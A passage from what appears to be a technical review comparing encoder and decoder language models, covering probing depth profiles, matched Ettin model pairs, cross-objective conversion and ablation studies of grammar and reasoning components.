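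The masked model and the translation encoder both have bidirectional attention, so the attention mask can't explain the difference between them. The left-to-right model differs from the masked one in both mask and objective, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It does show that looking only at the top layers would reveal a difference between encoders and decoders that may have little to do with how they process the rest of the text.

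### Depth profiles on formal-language tasks

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, compares depth profiles on three artificial tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, presented a reversal between tasks as its main result. The models are transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2, and two kinds of older recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, which also carry a running summary from token to token. All of them work from left to right and have four layers. They must give an answer at every position in the sequence:

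- Parity: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the answers are odd, odd, even, odd.
- $S_3$: the current arrangement of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations. There are six arrangements, and the order of the moves matters.
- Dyck-2: how many brackets are currently open, with two types of bracket. For "([()" the answers are 1, 2, 3, 2.

Jiang trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the correct answer. Guessing is right more often on parity than on the other tasks, so he also rescaled each accuracy $a$ to $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $c$ is one divided by the number of possible answers. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy. The table shows averages over four training runs.

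| Task | Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| $S_3$ | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| $S_3$ | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| $S_3$ | LSTM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Dyck-2 | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
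| Dyck-2 | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dyck-2 | LSTM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On parity, the answer becomes readable gradually across the transformer's layers, but mostly in the last layer of Mamba and the LSTM. On Dyck-2, it instead becomes readable almost at once in the transformer and gradually in the other two. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which other researchers had pretrained on ordinary text, showed a similar pattern after fine-tuning.

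"Reversal" is a rather strong word for these results, because the transformer is level with or ahead of Mamba at every layer on both parity and Dyck-2, to two decimal places. The gap appears at layer 3 on parity (0.21) and at layer 1 on Dyck-2 (0.18), so the effect of architecture at any given layer still depends on the task. The transformer's layer-3 parity score is an average of four runs that ranged from 0.27 to 0.95. On Dyck-2, the GRU's layer-1 score (0.94) is closer to the transformer's than to the LSTM's.

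Attention makes Dyck-2 easy because nesting depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. If a head attends equally to everything so far and counts an opening bracket as +1 and a closing one as −1, its average for "([()" is 0.5. Multiplying by the four positions gives the correct depth of 2. Jiang found that all four heads in the transformer's first layer spread their attention almost evenly, with a slight preference for recent tokens. Parity also depends on a count, but whether a count is odd or even is not a linear function of the count.

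In the first version of the paper, Jiang explained the grouping by saying that parity and $S_3$ involve updating a running state, while Dyck needs a stack, a memory of which brackets are still open. But nesting depth is also a running state, since a model can track it by adding or subtracting one at each step. Jiang withdrew the explanation. He had also used it to predict the profiles of three new tasks, and none of the predictions held for both the transformer and Mamba.

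In the most informative control, the models all trained on the same bracket strings, but one group learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and the other learned to predict the nesting depth. Jiang then probed both groups for the bracket type, using cases in which bracket counts and the last four tokens gave no clue. At layer 3, the probe's accuracy for transformers was 96% in the first group and 54% in the second, where chance is 50%. For Mamba it was 80% and 50%. An architecture's depth profile can therefore change with the training task, even when the input stays the same.

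The stage of training also matters, because differences in it can look like effects of architecture. In a first comparison of models with 1.4 billion parameters, the bracket type could be identified with near-chance accuracy in Pythia and 81% accuracy in Mamba, but the two models had not learned the task equally well. When Jiang compared them at similar task accuracy, all four measurements fell between 84% and 87%.

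Models with the same architecture, trained on the same task, can still have different layer-by-layer profiles. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes two kinds of solution that transformers learned for tracking permutations. In the first kind, the model computes whether the permutation is even or odd at around the second layer. A probe there gives the correct $S_3$ arrangement a probability of about one third, because parity narrows the six possible arrangements to three. The second kind does not have this intermediate step.

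None of these experiments includes an encoder, but they suggest that anyone comparing an encoder's depth profile with a decoder's should use several tasks and training runs, and check that both models have learned the tasks equally well.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe can recover information that the model never uses, for instance from a redundant copy that later layers ignore. It can also succeed by detecting something that is merely correlated with the property it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may mostly be recognising individual words, since many words nearly always belong to the same category.

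Another problem is that the probe, rather than the model, may have learned the task. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to help with this. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising the labels. The gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control is called selectivity. In a hypothetical example, a probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels is less convincing than one that scores 90% and 60%.

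When models differ in size, each model and layer needs its own control, because a probe on longer vectors has more weights and can memorise more. A linear probe for ten classes has 7,680 weights on BERT-base's 768-entry vectors, but 40,960 on the 4,096-entry vectors of many decoders. Jiang ran a control by exchanging whole sequences of answers between inputs. The control probes scored within 0.3 percentage points of guessing from position alone, so memorisation does not explain his high scores. But a control task can't show that the model uses the information. In the pretrained models Jiang tested on Dyck-2, the layer with the best probe was not the one where removing the probe's direction did the most damage.

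Shen and colleagues turn the probe around. Their encoding probe predicts the model's vectors from known features of the text, such as grammatical labels and word meanings. They then leave out one group of features at a time and measure how much the unexplained variance,

$$UV=\frac{SS_{res}}{SS_{tot}}$$

increases, where $SS_{res}$ is the sum of squared prediction errors and $SS_{tot}$ is the total variation in the vectors. If leaving out grammar makes the prediction worse even though the word features remain, grammar contributes something that word identity does not. They found that syntactic and lexical features did contribute independently.

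The study's only text model was BERT-base, and the others were versions of a speech model, so it does not compare encoders with decoders, or even two text encoders with each other. The method is worth applying to decoders, but this would need some care, because if one direction accounts for half the variance in a decoder's middle layers, $UV$ would largely measure how well the features predict that direction.

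### Comparisons with brain recordings

Some researchers compare models by using brain activity as a common reference. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used brain scans of six people reading 243 sentences. He trained a linear model to predict the scans from each language model's activations and tested it on sentences it had not seen. The highest score was 0.46 among the encoders and 0.65 among the decoders.

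Parra concludes that causal models are more faithful to human language processing, but differences in model size and in how he extracted the representations could each affect the scores. The best decoder, OPT-2.7B, has about eight times as many parameters as BERT-large, one of the two best encoders. He also used only the special token at the start of the text for the encoders, but averaged over all tokens for the decoders. An average keeps some information about every word, whereas masked training doesn't require the special token to summarise the sentence.

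When Parra set the position vectors to zero, scores fell in both encoders and decoders. Restoring them helped encoder heads generally, but in decoders it mainly helped certain heads. Some encoders still scored fairly well without position vectors, and he suggests that they can infer position from context on both sides. That seems unlikely, because a bidirectional transformer without position information gives the special token the same vector whatever the word order. The remaining score must come from which words are in the sentence.

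Most models in the study scored highest in their final layers, not at mid-depth as on embedding tasks. By contrast, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a study of four encoder-decoder models in which improvements in brain scores never peaked in the final layer. The best layer seems to depend on the prediction target.

### Comparing models with different numbers of layers

Many of these studies express depth as a percentage to plot models with different numbers of layers on the same axis. This assumes that a computation takes up the same fraction of the layers in every model. If a computation instead takes the first four layers in every model, it ends at 33% depth in the 12-layer BERT-base and at 5% in an 80-layer decoder, so the decoder would appear to finish much earlier. Counting layers from the bottom would align this computation but misalign the last layers, where both models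 prepare their output.

Layers also differ in size between models. The Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M models that Jiang compared have similar numbers of parameters outside the embeddings, but Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, so a Pythia layer has nearly twice as many parameters. On a bracket-counting task with real Python code, Pythia came within one percentage point of its best probe accuracy at 55% depth and Mamba at 83%. Some of that gap may reflect how the designers divided the networks into layers.

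Smaller choices can also shift a profile. Jiang points out that software for one model family records the vectors before each layer and software for another records them after it, so a naive comparison is off by one layer, or 8 percentage points of depth in a 12-layer model. When several layers reach perfect accuracy, choosing the best one is arbitrary, so Jiang takes the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum accuracy.

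In Weller and colleagues' matched pairs, both models have the same number of layers, which removes the problem of scale and lets researchers compare layer 6 of one with layer 6 of the other.

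## Performance comparisons, with and without matched training

Comparing models' accuracy on a task avoids some of the problems of comparing their activations, because 90% correct means the same thing in a 12-layer network as in an 80-layer one. It can also show directly whether the difference between architectures depends on the task. Until recently, however, most such comparisons used models that also differed in size, training data and training method.

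### Released models on language tasks and logic puzzles

In 2024, Nielsen and colleagues ranked encoders and decoders on ScandEval's four task families. A model's score is one plus the average number of standard deviations by which it trails the best model, so lower is better. In English, the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large led with 1.09, ahead of GPT-4 with 1.44. In Danish, GPT-4 led with 1.24, and the best encoder scored 1.39. In Icelandic, the two architectures tied.

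Nielsen and colleagues found that, in most languages, decoders tended to do well at question answering and badly at named-entity recognition and judging grammaticality. Decoders without instruction tuning were also better at question answering, so the researchers suspect that this advantage comes from the architecture or the pretraining.

Other explanations are possible. The encoders' 1,024 training examples per dataset may be enough to learn to label a tweet as positive or negative but too few to learn to find an answer in a long passage. Many of the decoders were far larger and had probably been pretrained on many questions and answers. Some may also have been trained on test items. Nielsen and colleagues raise this possibility for the English sentiment dataset, the only sentiment dataset on which decoders did substantially better than encoders.

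Roy, M and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from a narrower task, solving deduction puzzles, in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*. In one puzzle, Batman is kind and generous, anyone kind and generous is helpful, and anyone helpful is friendly, so it takes two steps to work out that Batman is friendly. They fine-tuned four models on 40,000 puzzles of up to seven steps and tested them on puzzles of up to eleven. A second test set replaced the adjectives with random strings such as "a#d}", so that the models could not rely on word meanings.

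| Model | Type | Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary words | Accuracy, random strings | AUC, ordinary words | AUC, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | encoder | 110M | 71% | 61% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| BART-Base | encoder-decoder | 139M | 74% | 55% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Flan-T5-Base | encoder-decoder | 250M | 76% | 54% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | decoder | 1.7B | 73% | 53% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

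AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would give 0.5. With ordinary words, BERT had the lowest accuracy of the four models but the highest AUC. With random strings, it had the highest accuracy but tied with Qwen on AUC. Whether the encoder beats the decoder depends on the measure.

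Qwen's AUC of 0.50 is also hard to reconcile with its accuracy of 73%. Slightly more than half of the statements are true, so a model can't reach 73% without telling many true statements from false ones. If the AUC were computed from Qwen's yes-or-no answers, it would be at least 0.7. The reported AUC must come from some other score, and the near-chance result may reflect how the experimenters extracted that score rather than how well Qwen reasons.

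Qwen has about 15 times as many parameters as BERT, and they used different pretraining data and tokenizers. The tokenizers matter most for the random strings, because BERT's tokenizer splits off every punctuation mark while Qwen's can merge several characters into one token. Roy and colleagues also report a single learning rate for all four models, which may have suited some better than others.

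GPT-5 solved nearly every puzzle in both sets without fine-tuning when allowed up to 5,000 tokens to reason and answer. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's architecture, but Roy and colleagues assume that it is a decoder. If so, a causal mask doesn't prevent a model from solving these puzzles, although the model may need to write out intermediate steps, as in the theory of Count3.

Roy and colleagues suggest that an encoder can combine all the rules at once, whereas a decoder has to backtrack when the rules come in the wrong order. If so, a decoder should do better when the rules appear in the order the proof uses them. Shuffling the rules would test the effect of the mask more directly than comparing average accuracy.

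### The Ettin pairs

Weller and colleagues removed most of these differences by training the Ettin suite, which contains an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models of each size differ only in their mask and objective. They have the same number of layers (7 in the smallest pair, 28 in the two largest pairs), width and learning rate, and were trained on the same roughly 2 trillion tokens of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. The 1B models were trained on only a third of the data because of a shortage of computing power.

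A shared training recipe can still favour one architecture. This recipe came from ModernBERT, an encoder, so it was more likely to put the decoders at a disadvantage. However, the decoders outperformed released decoders of similar size. The 150M decoder averaged 46.2 on ten standard tasks, compared with 45.2 for SmolLM2, and the 1B decoder averaged 59.0, compared with 56.6 for Llama 3.2 1B. The encoders were also competitive, with the 150M model scoring 88.9 on GLUE, compared with 88.4 for ModernBERT.

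In the table below, MNLI is the part of GLUE in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The retrieval score measures how highly a model ranks the passages relevant to a search query. The last two columns show averages over ten tasks that researchers normally use to test decoders.

| Size | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | Retrieval, encoder | Retrieval, decoder | Generative, encoder | Generative, decoder |
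|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

At every size, the encoder is better at MNLI and retrieval, and the decoder has the better generative average. Rescaling the scores can't remove this interaction between architecture and task, and neither model size nor training data can explain it. The effect on MNLI is fairly large, with the 150M encoder scoring 89.2 and the 400M decoder 88.2, although neither of the two smallest encoders beats the decoder one size up.

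The generative average hides a lot of variation, as the individual scores for the two largest pairs show.

| Task | What the model has to do | 400M encoder | 400M decoder | 1B encoder | 1B decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | answer multiple-choice science questions | 35.6 | 33.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |
| SciQ | answer multiple-choice science questions | 65.6 | 91.8 | 64.5 | 93.8 |
| Winogrande | decide which of two things a sentence refers to | 59.7 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 62.7 |
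| LAMBADA | predict the last word of a passage | 50.5 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 58.4 |
| HellaSwag | choose the most plausible continuation | 46.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 | 62.9 |
| TriviaQA | answer trivia questions from memory | 6.4 | 18.3 | 7.6 | 29.3 |

Weller and colleagues say that encoders do better on ARC and SciQ, and suggest this is because these tasks resemble classification. The SciQ claim seems to be a mistake. Their table comparing all the models appears to swap the decoders' scores on SciQ and SIQA, a test of social reasoning. In their separate table of decoder results, the 400M decoder scores 91.8 on SciQ. With the columns corrected, the encoder trails by 26 points on SciQ.

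The exception on ARC depends on model size. The encoder's lead shrinks from 7 points at 17M parameters to 2 points at 400M, and at 1B the decoder leads by 2.4 points. The two smallest decoders score below 25%, the expected score from guessing among four answers, so the encoder's lead at those sizes is unlikely to reflect much scientific knowledge. Weller and colleagues also describe the ARC score in two ways, as the harder set of questions alone and as an average of the easy and hard sets. Since ARC and SciQ are both multiple-choice science tests, the kind of question can't easily explain why the 400M encoder leads on ARC but trails far behind on SciQ.

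The attention mask doesn't obviously explain the pattern either. It should matter little on TriviaQA or LAMBADA, where nothing useful follows the blank. The decoder's modest lead on LAMBADA fits this, but on TriviaQA the 1B decoder scores almost four times as high as the encoder. That gap seems more likely to come from differences in how many facts the models learned or in how they have to give their answers.

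### Converting one kind of model into the other

Engineers often turn a large decoder into an encoder by briefly training it on masked tokens with a bidirectional attention mask. Weller and colleagues tested how well this works by training each finished model with the opposite attention mask and objective ("cross-objective training") for another 50 billion tokens, or again a third as many for the 1B models. For the converted decoders, they used a variant of masked training in which the model predicts a hidden token from the vector at the position before it, as a decoder would.

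| 400M model | MNLI | Retrieval | Generative average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Decoder converted to encoder | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| Encoder converted to decoder | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |
| Decoder | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |

Converting the decoder closed about two thirds of its gap with the encoder in retrieval, but slightly widened the gap on MNLI. Converting the encoder closed less than a fifth of its gap with the decoder on the generative tasks. At 17M and 68M parameters, converted encoders scored slightly higher on these tasks than ordinary decoders, but at 1B they scored almost 7 points lower.

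In the two middle rows, the model that started as an encoder and now has a causal mask beats the one that started as a decoder and now has a bidirectional mask on MNLI, at all six sizes. A bidirectional mask therefore isn't enough by itself to give a model an encoder's strengths. On retrieval, the model with the bidirectional mask wins at all six sizes, whichever way it started. Performance on MNLI seems to depend mainly on what a model learned early in training, while retrieval depends more on its latest training and mask.

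Weller and colleagues also compared the 1B decoder with the converted 1B encoder on two harder benchmarks. On GSM8k, a set of math word problems that require written solutions, the decoder scored 32.0 and the converted encoder 18.9. On the computer-science part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the converted encoder led by 37.0 to 27.0. The GSM8k result is solid because that benchmark has over a thousand problems. The MMLU result is much weaker, partly because the decoder's score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The test also appears to have had only 100 questions, since both scores are whole numbers, which would make the standard error of the difference about 6.6 points.

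Both conversions change the mask and the objective together, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The scores also don't measure what happened inside the models, which Kong and colleagues investigate by tracing circuits in converted decoders.

### A disagreement about how to train encoders

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about conversion. They trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters, most on about 100 billion tokens or less. They fine-tuned the models on 12 datasets, trying six learning rates and repeating each run with five random seeds.

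Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that, among models trained with only one objective, masked training was better for classifying texts and especially for question answering. In retrieval, its advantage shrank as the models got larger. For labelling individual tokens, such as in named-entity recognition, next-token training was at least as good, and clearly better at 610M parameters. They suggest that identifying a name may require less context from both sides, but they have not tested this.

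These results are close to the reverse of the pattern in ScandEval, where decoders did well at question answering and badly at named-entity recognition. The question-answering difference may come from fine-tuning. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave every model up to 32,000 examples per task, over 30 times as many as the ScandEval encoders received, and all the models answered in the same way. For named entities, ScandEval's decoders had to write a structured list, while here every model labelled each token. The fine-tuning used a bidirectional mask throughout, so these results don't describe ordinary decoders. Even so, it would be unwise to attribute the ScandEval pattern to architecture.

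They also found that training a model on next-token prediction for the first quarter of its steps and masked prediction for the rest worked better than using masked prediction throughout. In a further experiment, they took two finished 610M models, one trained on each objective, and trained both for another 22,000 steps on masked prediction. The model that had started with next-token prediction was clearly better at classifying texts, kept its lead in token labelling and caught up on the other tasks. In the Ettin suite, by contrast, the converted decoders had the lowest or nearly the lowest MNLI scores of the four models at each size.

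Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of training data. Next-token training has an advantage when data is limited, because it makes a prediction at nearly every token. They think 100 billion tokens is too few for masked training to catch up. The learning curves of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fit this explanation reasonably well. Next-token training was ahead for about the first 24 billion tokens in text classification and question answering, and for about the first 47 billion in retrieval. Masked training then caught up or overtook it. In token labelling, next-token training stayed ahead to the end.

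The amount of conversion may matter just as much. The additional 22,000 steps used about 52 billion tokens, roughly half as many as the original training. The Ettin decoders were converted with a similar number, 50 billion, but that was only 2.5% of their original training, so they had much more earlier training to overcome. Their masking rate was also lower, at 15% rather than 40%, so they made only about 7.5 billion masked predictions during conversion, compared with about 21 billion. Weller and colleagues chose a short conversion because that is what engineers usually do, so their result is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that a longer conversion would fail.

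Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues object that the Ettin study covers too few encoder tasks and doesn't vary the masking rate or the share of training devoted to each objective. In their own experiments, the best masking rate depended on the task and the size of the model. The released Ettin checkpoints, saved every 8.5 billion tokens, could be used to test the explanation about data. If it is right, the encoder's lead on MNLI should be much smaller, or reversed, in the checkpoints from the first 50 billion tokens.

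### What matched training leaves unmatched

Even in the Ettin pairs, which train on the same text, the encoder makes fewer predictions during training than the decoder. With 30% of tokens masked for most of training and 15% in the final phase, the encoders made roughly 590 billion predictions, compared with about 2 trillion for the decoders. Having fewer predictions to learn from can't easily explain why the encoders do better on MNLI, but it might help explain why they answer so few trivia questions correctly. To match the decoder's number of predictions at a 30% masking rate, an encoder would have to train on more than three times as much text, and the pair would then no longer have the same data.

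Encoders and decoders also generate their answers differently. For the generative tasks, Weller and colleagues gave the encoder a prompt followed by three mask tokens and an end-of-text marker, had it fill in the first mask, and repeated the process for each new token. The encoder's input therefore always indicates that the text is about to end. They acknowledge that encoders are poorly calibrated about where this marker belongs, and they adjusted the procedure for TriviaQA and LAMBADA. The procedure may account for some of the decoders' lead on generative tasks.

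A test of gender bias has the same problem. Weller and colleagues found that the Ettin encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than the decoders did, and they attributed this to masked training. However, the encoders filled in a blank, while each decoder's choice was the complete sentence to which it gave the highest probability. "They" can fit the blank well but make the rest of the sentence less likely, for example if a singular verb follows, and this may affect the two methods' results differently.

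The main problem is that the attention mask and the training objective still change together. Separating their effects would require training four models of the same size on the same data, one for each combination of mask and objective.

| | Next-token prediction | Masked prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | ordinary decoder | model that fills in blanks under a causal mask |
| Bidirectional mask | model that re-reads the whole text before each new token | ordinary encoder |

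Let $S$ be a model's score on a task, with $B$ or $C$ for a bidirectional or causal mask and $M$ or $N$ for masked or next-token prediction. The gap between an ordinary encoder and an ordinary decoder is then

$$S_{BM}-S_{CN}=(S_{BN}-S_{CN})+(S_{BM}-S_{BN})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the mask, and the second is the effect of the objective. For the 400M Ettin models on MNLI, the two add up to 3.1 points. The mask could account for all of that or none of it, or it could add 6 points while the objective subtracts 2.9. One can instead calculate the mask's effect from the two models trained with masked prediction, as $S_{BM}-S_{CM}$. If the result is different, the effect of the mask depends on the objective. Answering the question about kinds of task would require all four scores on several tasks.

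Both of the unusual models can be built. The encoders that Ewer and colleagues trained on next-token prediction belong in the bottom left cell. They take much more compute to train than decoders, because a decoder can learn from every position of a 1,000-token text in one pass, while such an encoder needs about 1,000 passes. For the top right cell, *WeDLM* (2025) shows that masked prediction doesn't require bidirectional attention. One way is to put the visible words first, labelled with their original positions, and the blanks after them, so that each blank can attend to every visible word under a causal mask. The visible words still can't all attend to each other, and *WeDLM* does not claim that the result is equivalent to a bidirectional model.

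A causal model that fills in blanks could be given only the words to the left of each blank, or all the visible words, rearranged to come before the blanks. Both versions use a causal mask, but only the first removes the context to the right. An experiment would need both to determine whether encoders benefit from the additional context or from the way their tokens interact.

Several experiments compare models that differ in only one respect. Changing only the attention mask raised GLUE scores in the T5 experiments, and changing only the training objective raised them in Zhang and colleagues' two-token experiment. But the two studies used different models and data, so the gains can't simply be added together.

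Masked diffusion models, like BERT, differ from decoders in both attention mask and training objective, so comparing one with a decoder changes both at once. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) describes their objective as very similar to BERT's, except that the share of masked tokens varies from text to text, anywhere from none to all. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) reports a small comparison that used the same data for both models, but the diffusion model also had 32% more parameters.

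A more selective test changes the mask within one kind of model. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) converts a decoder into a masked diffusion model that keeps the causal mask over the prompt and uses a bidirectional mask only over the text it fills in. It compares this design with a fully bidirectional mask, using the same starting weights and training. The two models differ only in the mask over the prompt, so the comparison can isolate the effect of that part. But both start from causally trained weights, which may favour the causal prompt mask, and *PreDiff-LM* leaves open whether its design would help a model trained from scratch.

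### Why a gap in scores does not identify a mechanism

Suppose a complete experiment showed that the mask causes the whole 3.1-point gap on MNLI. Several things could still be going on inside the models:

- Both could use the same algorithm to compare the two sentences, with the encoder making fewer errors because its word vectors are less ambiguous.
- They could run the same algorithm at different positions, with the decoder doing most of the work at the end of the second sentence.
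- The decoder could rely more on shortcuts, such as treating a "not" in the second sentence as a sign of contradiction, while the encoder matches the sentences phrase by phrase.

Only the last of these would be a difference in computation, and all three are compatible with the same scores. The models' similar scores on Winogrande also don't show that they resolve references in similar ways.

Detailed error patterns can help narrow down the possibilities. For example, if the decoder relied on the word "not", its accuracy should fall sharply on sentence pairs where the second sentence contains "not" but follows from the first. However, even a clear pattern would show only what the model responds to, not which components produce the response. The Ettin model pairs would be well suited to a search for those components.

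Roy and colleagues also examine their models' activations and describe the results as mechanistic evidence. They treat the changes in a model's activations over successive reasoning steps as a path and measure how similarly the path bends for puzzles of different depths. Across puzzles of 6 to 11 steps, the shape of BERT's paths changed the least and Qwen's changed the most. Roy and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT applies a consistent rule at each step. But over the same range of depths, BERT's accuracy with ordinary words fell from 80% to 53%, which is close to chance, so a stable shape isn't a good measure of whether the model is reasoning correctly. To show that BERT uses the path at all, they would have to alter it and see whether the answer changed.

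## Interventions on components in separately trained models

Much of the research that removes or replaces model components covers only decoders. It can show that different types of task depend on different components of a decoder, for example if removing some components damages grammar and removing others damages arithmetic. But testing for an architecture-by-task interaction also requires the same intervention in an encoder. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) compared encoders and decoders this way for one kind of grammatical task in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*.

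### Grammar and language units in decoders

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for units that respond to grammatical errors in seven decoders with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their units are entries in the residual stream. For each of the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP, they compared each unit's activation at the end of the grammatical sentences with its activation at the end of the ungrammatical ones. They kept the 1% of units with the largest value of

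$$t=\frac{\bar a_1-\bar a_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average size of the activation in each group of sentences, $s^2$ is its variance and $n$ is the number of sentences. They chose the units on half of the pairs, set them to zero, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points when they set a random 1% of units to zero.

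The effect varied a lot between models, although all seven have a causal mask. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B and 12.7 in Mistral 7B, but by only 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B.

Different kinds of agreement partly relied on the same units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("this hat", "those hats") and agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to. On average, each kind shared 15% to 23% of its units with the other two, but only 6% to 8% with other grammatical phenomena. Two random sets of this size would share about 1%.

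In a further control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others that changed a sentence's meaning but kept it grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped by 13% with the agreement units, which is not far below the overlap between different kinds of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word. They also acknowledge that they need further interventions to show how much the shared units matter.

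AlKhamissi and colleagues had found language-selective units in the same way, and zeroing these units damaged performance on language tasks more than zeroing the same number of non-selective units. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that this does not establish a language network. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing those values imprecisely can badly damage a model. Selecting units by large differences in activation may simply pick out these outliers.

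This objection is only partly convincing. The method doesn't favour a unit just because its values are large, since multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the top and the bottom of the formula for $t$ by 20 and leaves $t$ unchanged. However, if the selected units include outliers, setting them to zero will do more damage than setting typical random units to zero. A better control would use non-selective units with activations of similar size. Kryvosheieva and colleagues partly answered the objection for their own units. They split grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups and ran the same selection on different halves of the data, and the resulting sets overlapped by only 1%. If outliers dominated the selection, the overlap should have been much higher. They also found larger-than-random drops when they set units to their average value instead of zero.

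### Recall against reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tried to separate remembering a fact from working out an answer. They recorded activations on 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, identified the layers, heads and neurons that responded more strongly to one kind than the other, and then zeroed or replaced their activations.

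| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components (control) | −2% | −2% |

At face value, this is a double dissociation, in which damaging one set of components harms only recall and damaging the other harms only reasoning. This is more informative than a single dissociation, which could arise if one task were easier to disrupt. But with 30 prompts of each kind, each answer accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so a drop of 15 points is four or five answers.

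The recall and reasoning prompts also differ in more than the need to reason. One recall prompt is the six-word question "What is the capital of France?" The matching reasoning prompt has 17 words. It states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks what continent Paris is in. The model could answer without drawing an inference, either by copying "Europe" from the prompt or by recalling where Paris is. The other reasoning prompts, puzzles about the grammar of unfamiliar languages, are much more demanding, but they are also a different kind of text.

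Fartale and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers mainly support recall while later layers support reasoning. Their list of consistently specialised layers doesn't fit this very well, because the recall layers range from 3 to 25 and the only reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18. They also describe the pattern as consistent across the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, but they name only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in their methods section and list Llama and Mistral as future work in their conclusion. The study is at most weak evidence for a division between recall and reasoning layers in one decoder.

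### Circuits for formal and functional tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared five formal tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word, with five functional ones, such as tracking which object is in which box. They used five decoders with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for circuits made up of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, rather than setting activations to zero.

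To test a circuit for agreement, they ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet", but gave every connection outside the circuit the values it would have had for "The key on the cabinet". They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness,

$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\emptyset}{m-m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the unaltered model's score, $m_\emptyset$ is its score when every connection has the altered values, and $m_C$ is its score when only the circuit keeps the original ones. For agreement, the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. If the three scores were 0.8, −0.8 and 0.56, the faithfulness would be 1.36/1.6, or 85%. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached 85% for each task.

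The circuits were compared by overlap and by cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the total number found in either circuit. Cross-task faithfulness is how much of the model's performance on one task the circuit for another task can recover.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
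| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

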